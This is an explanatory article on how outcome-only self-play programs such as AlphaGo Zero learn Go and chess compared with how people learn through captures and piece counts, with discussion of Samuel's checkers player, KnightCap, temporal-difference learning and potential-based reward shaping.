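# Playing to win or playing for points: outcome-only objectives and human intermediate goals in game learning

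## The games, the objectives, and how self-play programs learn

Go and chess are two-player board games in which both players see the whole position and chance plays no part. Since the 1950s, researchers have used such games to test how well computers can search and learn. The strongest recent programs learn them differently from people. A person learning Go usually starts by trying to capture stones and later learns to surround territory, and a person learning chess counts pieces. Captures, territory and piece counts are intermediate goals, which players pursue during the game because they usually help to win. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, instead learned from an outcome-only objective, a training signal that records a win or a loss (in chess also a draw) and gives no credit for captures, territory or the size of the win.

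A program trained this way might never learn the heuristics people start with, or might learn them late or in a different order. It might also play oddly when far ahead or far behind, since a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

### The two games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty crossing of a 19 × 19 grid, and stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties, and connected stones of one colour share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. In a ladder, one player threatens capture move after move, and the defender never gains enough liberties to escape. A ladder can run across the whole board. The game ends when both players pass. Each side then scores one point for every crossing it occupies and every empty point it surrounds,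 which is its territory. White also receives komi, compensation for moving second, which is typically 7.5 points (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). If Black ends with 184 points and White with 177, komi raises White's score to 184.5, and White wins by half a point.

A chess player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Capturing pieces scores nothing in itself, but the side with more pieces usually wins, so players add up their material using conventional values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A player who gives up a rook for a bishop is two points down. The total is only a guide, because a player can give away a queen and deliver checkmate on the next move.

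For decades chess programs had this kind of count built in. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes their common design as a search function that looks ahead and an evaluation function that assigns each position a number. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation in Stockfish, the program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. It uses a long list of handcrafted features, including material values (with separate ones for the middlegame and the endgame), mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the search looks for the positions with the best sum.

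### One turn of the loop

That design worked much less well in Go. Plaat dates the first breakthrough to 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) arrived. MCTS samples promising lines of play, whereas older programs tried to examine every move. The second breakthrough came when DeepMind combined MCTS with deep neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not use them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in enough detail to follow a single game through it.

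The program contains one neural network with two outputs. Given a position s, the network returns a probability p for each possible move, covering the 361 crossings and passing, and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. AlphaGo used separate networks for these, a policy network for p and a value network for v, and both names are still used. The input consists only of the current stone positions, the positions over the previous seven moves, and whose turn it is. Training starts with random weights, so p and v are meaningless at first.

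To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation steps through the tree of possible moves, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions reached so far through that move. U is an exploration bonus that is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability and shrinks as the search visits them more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds the result to the average of every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program turns its visit counts for the candidate moves into probabilities, π, which usually favor much stronger moves than the network's initial probabilities, p.

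The program plays both sides like this until both pass, one resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. It then scores the board and keeps only the winner, not the margin of victory. It stores every position with its π and a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. A 200-move game therefore yields 200 records, with z changing sign from one to the next.

Training runs alongside. The program draws batches of 2,048 positions from its latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

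l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalizes wrong forecasts of the result. If the player to move won (z = 1), the penalty is 0.64 for a forecast of v = 0.2 and 0.01 for v = 0.9. Training includes many similar positions with different results, so the network minimizes the penalty by outputting the average result. If the player to move wins a fraction w of these positions, that average is w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1, so a 97% chance of winning corresponds to v = 0.94.

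The term −π · log p is smallest when p matches π, so training on it moves the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search. The weight decay term, c‖θ‖² with c at 0.0001, discourages large weights to guard against overfitting and contains nothing specific to Go.

The policy term adds no separate objective, because the search ranks moves by v, and v is trained on z. If the program comes to favor capturing stones, that can only be because captures raised its estimate of winning.

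After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network in generating self-play games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind extended to chess and shogi, skips this test and keeps updating one network. It also allows draws, scored as z = 0, so its v estimates the expected result, whereas AlphaGo Zero's v estimates the probability of winning. In chess, a v of 0.5 could mean 75% wins and 25% losses, or half wins and half draws.

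"Outcome-only" describes only the objective, and the program has other information. AlphaGo Zero has the rules of Go, the list of legal moves and the symmetries of the board. It simulates captures correctly from its first game but is given no indication that they are valuable.

### Crediting a result to its moves

The hard part of learning from z is working out which moves were responsible for it, a problem called temporal credit assignment. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, a 2022 thesis, illustrates the problem with chess, where the key moves may come early but the player learns the result only at the end of the game. In Go the delay is hundreds of moves long. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the signal as diluted over such long delays, so that a program needs a lot of data to trace the result back to the opening moves.

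Suppose Black plays well for thirty moves, lets a large group die on the next one, and loses. Every position in that game is labeled a Black loss, including those where Black was ahead, so the network cannot distinguish the blunder from the good moves using this game alone. Over thousands of games, positions where such a group is alive come mostly from Black wins and positions where it is dead mostly from Black losses, so the network learns different values of v for them. The search then finds that v drops sharply after the losing move, and the policy target shifts away from that move. Individual moves are thus judged by differences in v, which are only as accurate as the average outcomes v is learned from.

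Estimating the averages takes many games. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games of about 200 moves each, which is close to a billion positions, each with its own π, but only 4.9 million results. Wu describes the value signal as "only one noisy binary result per entire game" and considers the shortage a main bottleneck in this kind of training.

An obvious remedy is to reward the program for progress during the game, and a classic example is rewarding a chess program for taking enemy pieces. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a page of study notes on reinforcement learning, gives the standard warning that such a program may pursue captures even if it loses the game as a result.

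### Four ways in for an intermediate goal

A human idea can get into a program through its reward or through three other routes, which affect play quite differently.

When captures or points are included in the reward or the utility, which is the number that the search maximises, the program will give up some winning chances to get more of them. How much it gives up depends on their weight.

When a quantity is used as an auxiliary target, the network has to predict it during training in addition to its main outputs. Wu's program KataGo learns to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end. Wu's reason is credit assignment. If a player lost because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show the cause, but the ownership prediction is wrong in that corner, so training can correct the network there. A prediction like this can shape the network without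 directly influencing the choice of move. For example, KataGo also predicts the opponent's next move, and Wu notes that this output is not used in actual play.

An input feature is a fact that the programmer computes and gives to the network along with the stones. KataGo's network receives liberty counts and marks for stones that a ladder would capture, so it doesn't have to work out ladders for itself. This matters a lot for any claim about when a program "discovers" them. The network still has to learn from results whether catching stones in a ladder is good.

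Starting values put human ideas into a program's weights before self-play begins. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists earlier chess and checkers programs that began with hand-selected piece values, and AlphaGo Master, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, was first trained on human games. Later learning can erase the influence of these starting values, but if a program ends up with sensible piece values, it is hard to tell how much of that came from learning.

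AlphaGo Zero used none of the four, which makes it a clean test case. The same quantity can also enter by more than one route. For example, KataGo predicts the final score as an auxiliary target and separately includes some of that score in its utility.

### Pursuing a quantity and predicting with it

Saying that a program "values material" could mean two different things. One program pursues material, meaning it would take more even when doing so lowers its chance of winning. Another uses material as a predictor, meaning extra pieces raise its estimate of winning and it would stop preferring them wherever they didn't raise it. The two programs play the same moves in most positions, because being a rook up usually wins. They differ only where taking material lowers the chance of winning, so those are the positions worth examining.

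Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation is hard to classify. Its programmers tuned the weights to win games, so material serves as a predictor of winning. But the search maximises the weighted sum, so when the sum overrates a pawn, the program will take it and end up in a worse position.

A made-up Go position illustrates the difference. Black is ahead and has two candidate moves. Move A captures six stones and wins 97% of the time, with an average final margin of about 11 points. Move B captures none and wins 98% of the time, with an average margin of about 3. A smaller lead can be safer if the margin varies less. If final scores follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 6 points after A and 1.5 after B, perhaps because A leaves a fight unsettled and B ends it.

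| What the program maximises | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 97% | 98% | B |
| Average margin in points | 11 | 3 | A |
| Captured stones | 6 | 0 | A |
| Win value plus KataGo's score bonus | about 0.99 | about 0.91 | A |

The last row uses KataGo's formula, which adds a limited bonus for points to the win value, measured from −1 to +1. The figures assume a bonus weight of 0.4, which Wu used for most of the main training run, and a forecast 7-point lead before the move. Move B scores 0.02 higher on winning but roughly 0.1 lower on the bonus, so move A scores higher overall.

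A program that predicts the score as an auxiliary target but chooses moves by win probability alone would still play B, even though its score forecast would be 8 points higher for A. A program with liberty counts among its inputs would also play B. A program that starts with a value assigned to captures might play A early in training and switch to B as results accumulated.

Go players call a choice like B a slack move, one that gives up points although a better-scoring move was available, and AlphaGo did play slack moves. The objective of such a program ignores the margin of victory, so it does not favour small wins over large ones. A bigger lead is usually also safer, and when it is, an outcome-only program will build the bigger lead. Late in a won game, though, a dozen moves may all win more than 99% of the time. The differences between them are then smaller than the network's errors, and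 the objective does not steer the program towards the move that a person would call best.

When the program is behind, the same arithmetic favours risk. Suppose one move loses by 2 points almost every time and wins 1% of games, while another loses by 20 points on average but wins 5%. A player who cares about the score chooses the first move, but an outcome-only program chooses the second and loses by a wide margin if the gamble fails.

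## How people learn Go and chess

Hardly anyone teaches Go or chess using only the result of the game. Go teachers usually make capturing a stone the first goal.

### Capturing first, territory later

Yasuda Yasutoshi, a Japanese professional player, made a beginners' game out of capturing stones. In capture Go, which many players call atari Go, the first player to capture anything wins. DeMaiffe's *A Trip with Yasuda Sensei* describes how he taught it to Japanese schoolchildren. He asked a child to surround a stone on the demonstration board, and the child usually put down eight stones. He then asked who could do it with four, and showed that fewer are enough at the side and in the corner. Two teams then played each other. When a team saved a threatened stone, he showed them the capture they had just avoided.

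The American Go Association's *Capture Game Teaching Method* recommends playing capture Go on a 9 × 9 or 7 × 7 board and estimates that young children can learn the rules in two minutes. They can ignore ko (the rule against repeating a position), which groups are safe, and the counting of points. Most people also play without passing, so both sides must keep moving. If neither side can force a capture, and Black has ten safe points left to fill while White has six, White runs out first and has to expose a group. Surrounding more space is therefore a good way to win at capture Go, which reverses the full game, where players capture stones to gain territory.

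From there a teacher can raise the target to five or ten stones, and then make the winner whoever captures the most. Go Magic's *Play Atari Go Online*, a practice page for beginners, has targets of one, three, five and seven. As the targets rise, the Association expects players to begin surrounding territory. The teacher can then explain that once the only moves left are inside a player's own territory, both players may as well stop and count.

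Many courses next teach ladders and "life and death", which covers which groups the opponent can capture. A group with two separate empty points inside it, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. The online course *Learn to Play Go Already!* teaches capturing, ending and counting a game, living groups, ladders and opening strategy, in that order. Beginners thus learn ladders early, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned them late in its training.

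Some teachers introduce capture later. In *Go A Complete Introduction to the Game*, Cho begins with four sample games on a 9 × 9 board and the method of counting the score, and leaves the capture rule until the second chapter. He attributes much of Go's reputation for difficulty to the number of intersections beginners face on the standard board.

### Piece values before positional ideas

Checkmate is easy to state as the goal of chess, but some teachers still delay teaching it. Rob Brunia and Cor van Wijgerden developed the Steps Method in the Netherlands in 1987, and it is now the official course of the Dutch chess federation. The New In Chess page for *Manual for Chess Trainers Step 1* lists fifteen basic lessons. Attacking and capturing come third, defending fifth and check sixth, with checkmate in lessons 7 and 8. The page describes this as postponing mate "as long as possible" and says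 the approach works perfectly, but New In Chess sells the manual and gives no figures to support the claim.

Lesson 10 covers the profitable exchange, in which a player gives up a piece for a more valuable one, such as a knight for a rook. A pupil needs to know the piece values to recognise such a trade. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes these values as among the first things a beginner learns, and AlphaZero learned similar values through self-play.

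Other teachers simplify the game. ChessTech, a chess education site, advises beginners to learn how the pieces move first and leave checkmate, castling and pawn promotion for later. A common exercise uses only pawns, and the first player to get one across the board wins. Like capture Go, this exercise has a clear ending and needs only a few of the rules.

Chess students learn king safety early, as a practical habit. Lesson 9 of the Steps Method teaches castling, which moves the king behind its pawns. Positional ideas come much later. The guidance to *Step 3 Extra (2020), from the Delancey UK Schools' Chess Challenge*, describes a workbook that deals almost exclusively with winning material and checkmating patterns. According to *The Steps Method for learning and teaching chess*, positional lessons on making pieces more active and reducing weaknesses take up more room in the sixth and last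 step, which strong tournament players also use.

### Feedback within a few moves

Intermediate goals give players feedback on a move sooner than the final result does. A Go beginner who leaves a stone with one liberty can lose it on the next turn and see which move was at fault. A chess player who leaves a knight undefended learns the same way. Players can check their progress toward these goals by looking at the board, although *Intuition in chess* points out that counting up to 24 pieces in a middlegame position takes more than five seconds.

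Territory is much harder to judge halfway through a game, and a beginner learns very little about any single move from the final result. A Go proverb advises beginners to lose their first fifty games as quickly as possible. In *How should we teach go to new players?*, antti (2020) estimates that a beginner's game on a small board takes at least 15 minutes, so fifty losses take at least 12.5 hours and give the beginner fifty results. At 15 minutes each, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take a person about 140 years without a break.

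Horgan and Morgan (1986), in *Chess and Education*, describe something close to outcome-only learning in people. Their main research covered about 50 children aged 6 to 18, mostly from one well-coached school club near Memphis, with ratings from 1100 to over 2500. They also visited schools where enthusiastic teachers who knew little chess encouraged daily play. The children there had very little skill and no sense of strategy. Horgan and Morgan say these children received only "outcome feedback", meaning whether they had won or lost.

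This was an informal observation. Horgan and Morgan give neither the number of schools nor ratings for the untaught players, who also lacked explicit teaching of principles and practice drills. The contrast with the coached children still shows what a coach adds. After a tournament, coach and pupil replay the recorded game and try out moves the pupil rejected, so the pupil learns which decisions changed its course.

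### The order in which people improve

Authors choose the order of lessons, and pupils may not learn the ideas in that order. A pupil may understand captures long before using them well, or pick up a sense of space without being taught it. A proper test would follow the same learners for years and measure when each idea begins to affect their moves. The evidence below is less direct.

Some of the evidence is anecdotal. In Go Magic's *How AI Changed Go Study*, Benjamin Teuber says he first tried Go at home with a small rule book and a full-size board, and that the games were "mostly about capturing stones". No teacher had told him to play like that, though the capture rule may have suggested it. He got bored and put the board away for a couple of years.

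In *The geometry of expertise* (2014), Leone, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using games from a free internet chess server between weaker players, rated 1000 to 1400, and between stronger players, rated above 1900. Each group had 35 sets of 5,000 games, with three minutes per player for the whole game. The weaker players more often replied close to the square where the opponent had just moved and more often moved the same piece twice in a row. They also had fewer pieces left from move 3 through move 40. The differences were small, but they appeared again in games with 5 and 15 minutes per player.

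Weaker players, then, seem to focus on one piece and one part of the board. That would make a goal such as "win this knight" easier to follow than "improve your position". But the weaker players also placed their rooks nearer the enemy king by move 30 and brought their queens out sooner, which the researchers interpreted as a more direct attempt at checkmate. Some beginners therefore go for the king too soon, rather than collecting pieces first and thinking about the king later.

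Horgan and Morgan measured how much of a chess position children take in at once. The children copied a position from the bottom of a box onto another board, looking back as often as they needed. The youngest and lowest-rated children placed about two and a half pieces per glance, while the highest-rated player copied the whole position after one look. Across the sample, though, pieces per glance correlated more strongly with school grade (0.38) than with chess rating (0.25), so part of what looks like chess learning in children comes from getting older.

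Move prediction gives the most detailed evidence. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia, a set of nine neural networks with an AlphaZero-style design but no search, trained to predict the next human move. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games by players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The researchers tested the networks on 10,000 other games per band, or roughly 500,000 positions. Among the networks whose results they tabulated, each had a best accuracy between 50.8% and 52.9%, usually on players one band above its training data. Versions of Stockfish with limited search depth matched between 33% and 41% of human moves.

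If people learned in the same stages as a self-play program, a half-trained program should play like a weak human player. The researchers could check this by testing versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training. Leela's ratings are on their own scale and cannot be compared with human ratings.

| Leela version | Highest share of human moves matched, any band | Agreement with the Maia network for 1100-rated players |
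|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 26.3% | 32% |
| 1600 | 31.4% | 39% |
| 2200 | 37.1% | 48% |
| 2700 | 40.2% | 54% |
| 3200 | 46.0% | 57% |

The strongest version came closest to the network trained on the weakest players. An early version of Leela plays almost at random, whereas a person rated 1100 recaptures pieces and avoids simple threats. A strong program stopped early in training is therefore a poor match for a weak person. However, these figures compare only moves, and a program could learn about material before king safety, as people might, and still choose different moves along the way.

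The Maia networks also show that human improvement is gradual. The networks for 1100-rated and 1900-rated players chose the same move in 65% of positions, although each predicts only the most likely move and so leaves out a lot of variation between individuals. *Maia-2 (2024)* replaced the separate networks with a single model that uses both players' ratings. It predicted moves better than the earlier networks at most levels of move quality.

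None of this shows what a player was aiming for. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess (2025)* notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move. A network can predict that an 1100-rated player will take a pawn without showing whether the player counted material or saw an attack along the open line. Maia also compares different people at one time, so it cannot show the order in which any one of them learned things.

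### When the nearer goal misleads

Beginners who have spent weeks trying to capture stones often keep doing so after the goal has changed to scoring more points. Suppose Black chases three White stones across the board and captures them, which is worth about six points because Black gains three and White loses three. If White's replies have meanwhile walled off twenty points on the other side, Black is worse off for the chase.

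antti, who runs a Go teaching site, describes the move from capture Go to the real game as abrupt, because the learner suddenly has to care about a difficult new idea, territory. He remembers a player at his school club in Finland complaining loudly that an older student had taught him to capture stones and so "warped his whole go career". That is one person's grievance, and antti still prefers capture Go to reciting the full rules.

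Teachers have two ways to deal with the habit. One is to make giving up stones worthwhile. The American Go Association suggests introducing territory and then showing that a player can let the opponent capture a few stones to gain more territory. The other is to choose a first goal that needs no later correction. In jun-go ("pure Go"), by the professional Ō Meien, the player with more stones on the board at the end wins. Players therefore fill in the space they have surrounded, so territory matters without anyone having to explain it. Apart from a small adjustment for the eyes that each group must keep, this gives the same result as ordinary counting.

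Piece counting causes similar trouble in chess. A player whose rook guards the back row, where the king is hemmed in by its own pawns, can gain a point by using the rook to take a free pawn. The opponent's rook can then move to the back row and give checkmate. A player with an extra queen can also leave the opponent with no legal move while the opponent's king is not in check, which is stalemate, a draw. The Steps Method teaches draws two lessons after profitable exchanges, and its extra lessons for the first step include one on defending against mate.

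At a higher level, players struggle to weigh material against everything else. *Intuition in chess* lists the criteria that manuals teach, which overlap with the features in Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation. It notes that manuals usually don't say how to combine these criteria. Readers have to judge for themselves whether, for example, more space makes up for an exposed king. Very strong players rarely go through such a list and instead judge the position as a whole.

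### Playing with a lead

Strong players also play for the result, most clearly when they are winning. Suppose a Go player counts 70 points of territory for Black and 55 for White, plus White's 7.5 for komi, so Black is about 7.5 ahead. White now threatens a large Black group. Black can give up three points to add a stone that makes the group safe, and still win by 4.5. If White had 65 points of territory, Black would already be 2.5 behind, and the same safe move would lose the game. Black would have to leave the group alone and take points elsewhere.

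The first choice is a deliberate slack move. People cannot calculate a win probability to the nearest percent, so they use their lead in points to judge how much they can give up for safety. Unlike a beginner who tries to capture as many stones as possible, a strong player protecting a lead uses the points to predict the result.

Chess players follow the same logic when they trade pieces while ahead. An extra knight may not matter much while both sides have queens and rooks, because the opponent can still attack the king. Once those pieces are gone, the knight can attack pawns that only the opposing king can defend. The usual advice is therefore to trade pieces but keep some pawns, since a king and knight alone cannot force checkmate. A player may even give back a pawn to reach such an ending.

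Trading pieces when ahead is standard advice, but it is hard to tell from the data whether players follow it. Leone and colleagues found that weaker players reduced the number of pieces sooner, and suggest that they did so to save mental effort. But the study does not separate players who were ahead from those who were behind, and weaker players may have lost some of those pieces rather than traded them, so the faster reduction is not in itself a sign that they were protecting a lead.

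McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's measure of mistakes would suit such a comparison. They converted Stockfish's evaluations into winning chances, based on how often people on Lichess won from positions with similar evaluations, and called a move a blunder if it lowered the player's chances by at least ten percentage points. Giving up a pawn would rarely be a blunder for a player who is a queen ahead, but it could easily be one in a level endgame.

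## Early programs that learned with piece counts: Samuel's checkers player and KnightCap

Programmers gave early learning programs a piece count to start with, much as chess teachers do with their pupils, and the programs learned other things from playing.

### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that ran on an IBM 704 computer. A checkers player wins by leaving the opponent without a legal move, usually by capturing every piece. Samuel's program looked at least three moves ahead in most positions and scored the positions it reached. It then chose its move assuming that the opponent would always make the reply worst for the program.

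The score was a weighted sum of terms, like Stockfish's, and Samuel called the weights coefficients. The main term was the piece advantage. A king (a piece that has reached the far side) counted one and a half times as much as an ordinary piece. The other terms, such as freedom of movement, came from a list of 38, of which the program used 16 at a time. Samuel reasoned that a program able to look ahead to the end of the game would only need to check whether the game was still in play. Since his program could not look that far ahead, it had to use the piece count in place of the result. He had also tried scoring positions without the usual checkers concepts, but none of those attempts worked.

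The program learned by comparing its scores at different points in a game. Suppose it gave a position a score of 4, and one move later its look-ahead from the new position returned 10. Samuel called the difference, here +6, delta. A positive delta suggested that the first score had been too low, so the terms that had raised it deserved more weight and those that had lowered it deserved less. The program tracked how often each term's sign agreed with delta's and set the coefficients accordingly. It gave delta double weight when the piece count had changed.

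Samuel never let the program adjust the piece-advantage term, which defined the program's goal. If the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

A footnote gives a second reason for keeping the piece count as a fixed term. The learning procedure rewarded agreement between earlier and later scores, which a program can achieve perfectly without knowing anything about checkers. If its only term counted the squares on the board, it would score every position 64, and delta would always be zero, leaving nothing to correct. The piece count prevented this because captures change it.

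Winning and losing had a smaller part in the learning. In self-play, a version called Alpha adjusted its coefficients after each move, while another, Beta, kept its coefficients fixed throughout the game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta copied Alpha's coefficients. Typically after three losses, the program set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero to make it try a different approach. The program therefore used game results to evaluate whole sets of coefficients, not individual moves. Within a game, the program played to gain pieces, and the adjustable terms largely served to predict those gains.

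In the first 28 games, at least 20 different terms had the largest coefficient at some point. Samuel made the learning steadier, and in the next series Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6. The program learned to play a good middle game and usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead, but its openings stayed weak. Years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported a much better learning method, but the program still could not beat checkers masters.

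Samuel also had trouble with won positions. Two kings almost always beat one, so a program that has stored the scores of all such positions will score every move as a win and can't pick out the one that makes progress. An outcome-only Go program has the same problem when a dozen moves all win. Samuel solved this by shrinking the score slightly for each move of look-ahead, which made the program choose the quickest win when ahead and the longest resistance when behind. He wrote that several early attempts at learning had failed for lack of this "sense of direction".

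### Piece values from results

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton formalised in 1988, also compares successive estimates. It moves each estimate towards the next, but it moves the final estimate towards the actual win or loss. A program that rated every position at 50% would be wrong by half a point at the end of every decisive game, so Samuel's square-counting program would no longer appear perfect.

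A setting called λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, controls how strongly later changes in the estimated chance of winning affect the corrections to earlier estimates. Suppose a player estimates its winning chances at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on three successive moves and then loses. The differences are +0.1, +0.3 and −0.9. The table shows the correction to each estimate before the program scales it down by a learning rate.

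| Estimate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | +0.30 | −0.56 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With λ = 0, the first two estimates rise even though the player lost, because each moves only towards the next estimate. They fall over later games, as the estimates after them fall. With λ = 1, every estimate moves directly towards the result, which is how AlphaGo Zero trained its value output.

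Beal and Smith (1997) used this method to learn the relative values of the chess pieces. Smith's 1999 thesis, *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, covers the same line of work and gives the detailed figures. The program's evaluation had only five numbers, one for each type of piece except the king, and all five started at 1. It added up the material on each side and converted the difference into a chance of winning. For example, with a pawn worth 0.60 on its internal scale, a two-pawn lead meant a 77% chance.

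The program then played itself for 10,000 games, looking four turns ahead (two for each side) and choosing at random among moves that were equal in material. Smith ran this five times with λ at 0.95. In the run he plots, the queen's value quickly rose above those of the other pieces, and the full ranking of the pieces was in place after a few hundred games. The averages over the five runs appear below, with results from a five-turn search for comparison.

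| Values | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Learned, four turns ahead | 1 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 |
| Learned, five turns ahead | 1 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 4.06 | 8.11 |

In matches of 2,000 games, the values learned with a four-turn search scored 58–59% against the textbook ones. Learned values also won at every other depth Smith tried, from one turn to six. The two rows of learned values probably differ because fixed-depth search can favour one side depending on who moves last. So the best value for a queen depends partly on the program using it, and Smith warns that programs with positional terms might need different numbers.

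When Smith had the program choose its moves at random, it learned nothing useful from 10,000 games. With weak searches, it learned slowly and erratically, which he attributed to poor play, since the side with more material often failed to win. A program can learn from results that a rook is valuable only if the player with the extra rook tends to win.

Smith stresses that the program had no chess knowledge beyond the rules, which slightly overstates the case. It could evaluate only material, and because every value started at 1, from the first game it preferred having more pieces. It learned how much each piece was worth compared with the others. In a later study, Beal and Smith started the values at zero and also learned values for placing pieces on particular squares, again from self-play alone.

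The method also worked in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess for which experts prefer not to assign piece values. Smith's learned values scored 55% against those published by the developer of YSS, the program that was the 1997 computer shogi champion, although both sides used a search that counted only material.

### KnightCap

KnightCap was a chess program with a far larger evaluation function than Samuel's checkers player, covering features such as castling, weak pawns and the squares pieces occupy. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver set every positional weight to zero and gave the pieces values common in chess programs at the time: 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen. They then let the program play people and other programs on a free internet chess server.

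Chess programs score a position by evaluating the one at the end of the line of play they expect, so KnightCap learned from those end positions instead of the ones on the board. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning* page, Samuel had already solved this problem, and Beal and Smith and the KnightCap team independently rediscovered the solution. KnightCap also ignored sudden improvements in its position unless it had predicted the opponent's move, so that it wouldn't learn to rely on opponents' blunders.

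Over 25 games without learning, KnightCap's rating for fast games was about 1650, a decent club level. It made no short-term tactical errors but had no positional knowledge. With learning on and λ at 0.7, it reached 2150 after 308 games and three days, a level that Baxter and colleagues equate with a human master. *TDLeaf(lambda)*, a related paper by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, gives 2100 for the same number of games, which is within the quoted uncertainty of about 50 points. Two repeat runs ended at a similar strength, although one took nearly twice as many games, partly because the program had less memory at first.

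To find out how much the starting values mattered, the researchers set every weight, including those for the queen and for positional features, to the value of a pawn. KnightCap's rating began at about 1250 and reached only about 1550 after more than 1,000 games, roughly 100 points below where the version with piece values had started.

This is good evidence that removing sensible piece values slows learning, but it doesn't show that the program would never have found them. Baxter and colleagues stopped the run without knowing whether the weights would have settled on good values. The experiment also spoiled the positional weights, so it can't separate their effect from that of the material weights. And with λ at 0.7, KnightCap was learning partly from its own estimates of later positions, which were badly wrong early in training. The researchers suggested starting with λ = 1, so that the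 program would learn only from results until its estimates improved.

Training by self-play also worked poorly. Starting again with the good piece values, KnightCap played 600 games against itself, about twice as many as in the original run. It then scored 11% over 100 games against the version trained online, a gap of roughly 360 rating points. Baxter and colleagues attributed this to repetition, since a program that always chooses the same move in the same position keeps playing similar games. Online opponents led KnightCap into positions it misjudged, and it faced stronger opponents as its rating rose.

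The result is only limited evidence about self-play in general. Smith's program also taught itself, but it chose at random among equal moves, played 10,000 games and had only five numbers to learn. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. The journal version of the KnightCap paper, *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (2000), lists speed of play as one reason self-play had worked so well in backgammon, where the dice also add variety.

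### Adding a reward without changing the best move

Samuel and the KnightCap team put piece counts into the evaluation. Paying the learner for captures instead can teach it to prefer captures to winning. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that avoids this:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current position and s′ is the next one. The potential Φ can be any number the programmer assigns to a position, such as the material lead. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, but in board games it is usually 1. The learner receives F on every move in addition to its ordinary reward for winning.

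According to the theorem, the best policy (the best choice of move in every position) stays the same. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a game add up to (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) and so on, and everything cancels except the last potential and the first. If the potential is zero once the game is over, the total is −Φ₀. The course notes *Reward Shaping* give the general rule that the value of every move falls by the potential of the position it starts from. All the moves in a position lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

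The earlier Go example shows the difference. Move A captures six stones and has a win value of 0.94, while move B captures none and has a win value of 0.96. Suppose neither player captures anything else in the game.

| Extra reward | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.96 | B |
| 0.01 for each captured stone | 0.94 + 0.06 = 1.00 | 0.96 | A |
| Potential of 0.01 for each captured stone | 0.94 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.94 | 0.96 | B |

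In the last row, the learner gains 0.06 for the capture and loses it when the game ends. The gain and loss also cancel with a discount. If γ = 0.9 and the game ends one step after the capture, the learner gains 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054, then loses 0.06, which the discount also reduces to 0.054. But if the programmer forgets to reset the potential to zero at the end, the learner keeps the reward and chooses A again.

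Here, a plain bonus below about 0.0033 per stone would leave B as the better move, but there is no general guarantee that a plain bonus is harmless. In an example from Brown University lecture slides (2024), a soccer robot earns a reward for getting the ball, and enough of these rewards can outweigh the reward for scoring goals. The slides also state that for any extra reward that doesn't come from a potential, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. KataGo's score bonus, for instance, is meant to change which move is best.

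### With an opponent

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) describe the guarantee as applying to a single agent in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A game has a second player, who may also be learning.

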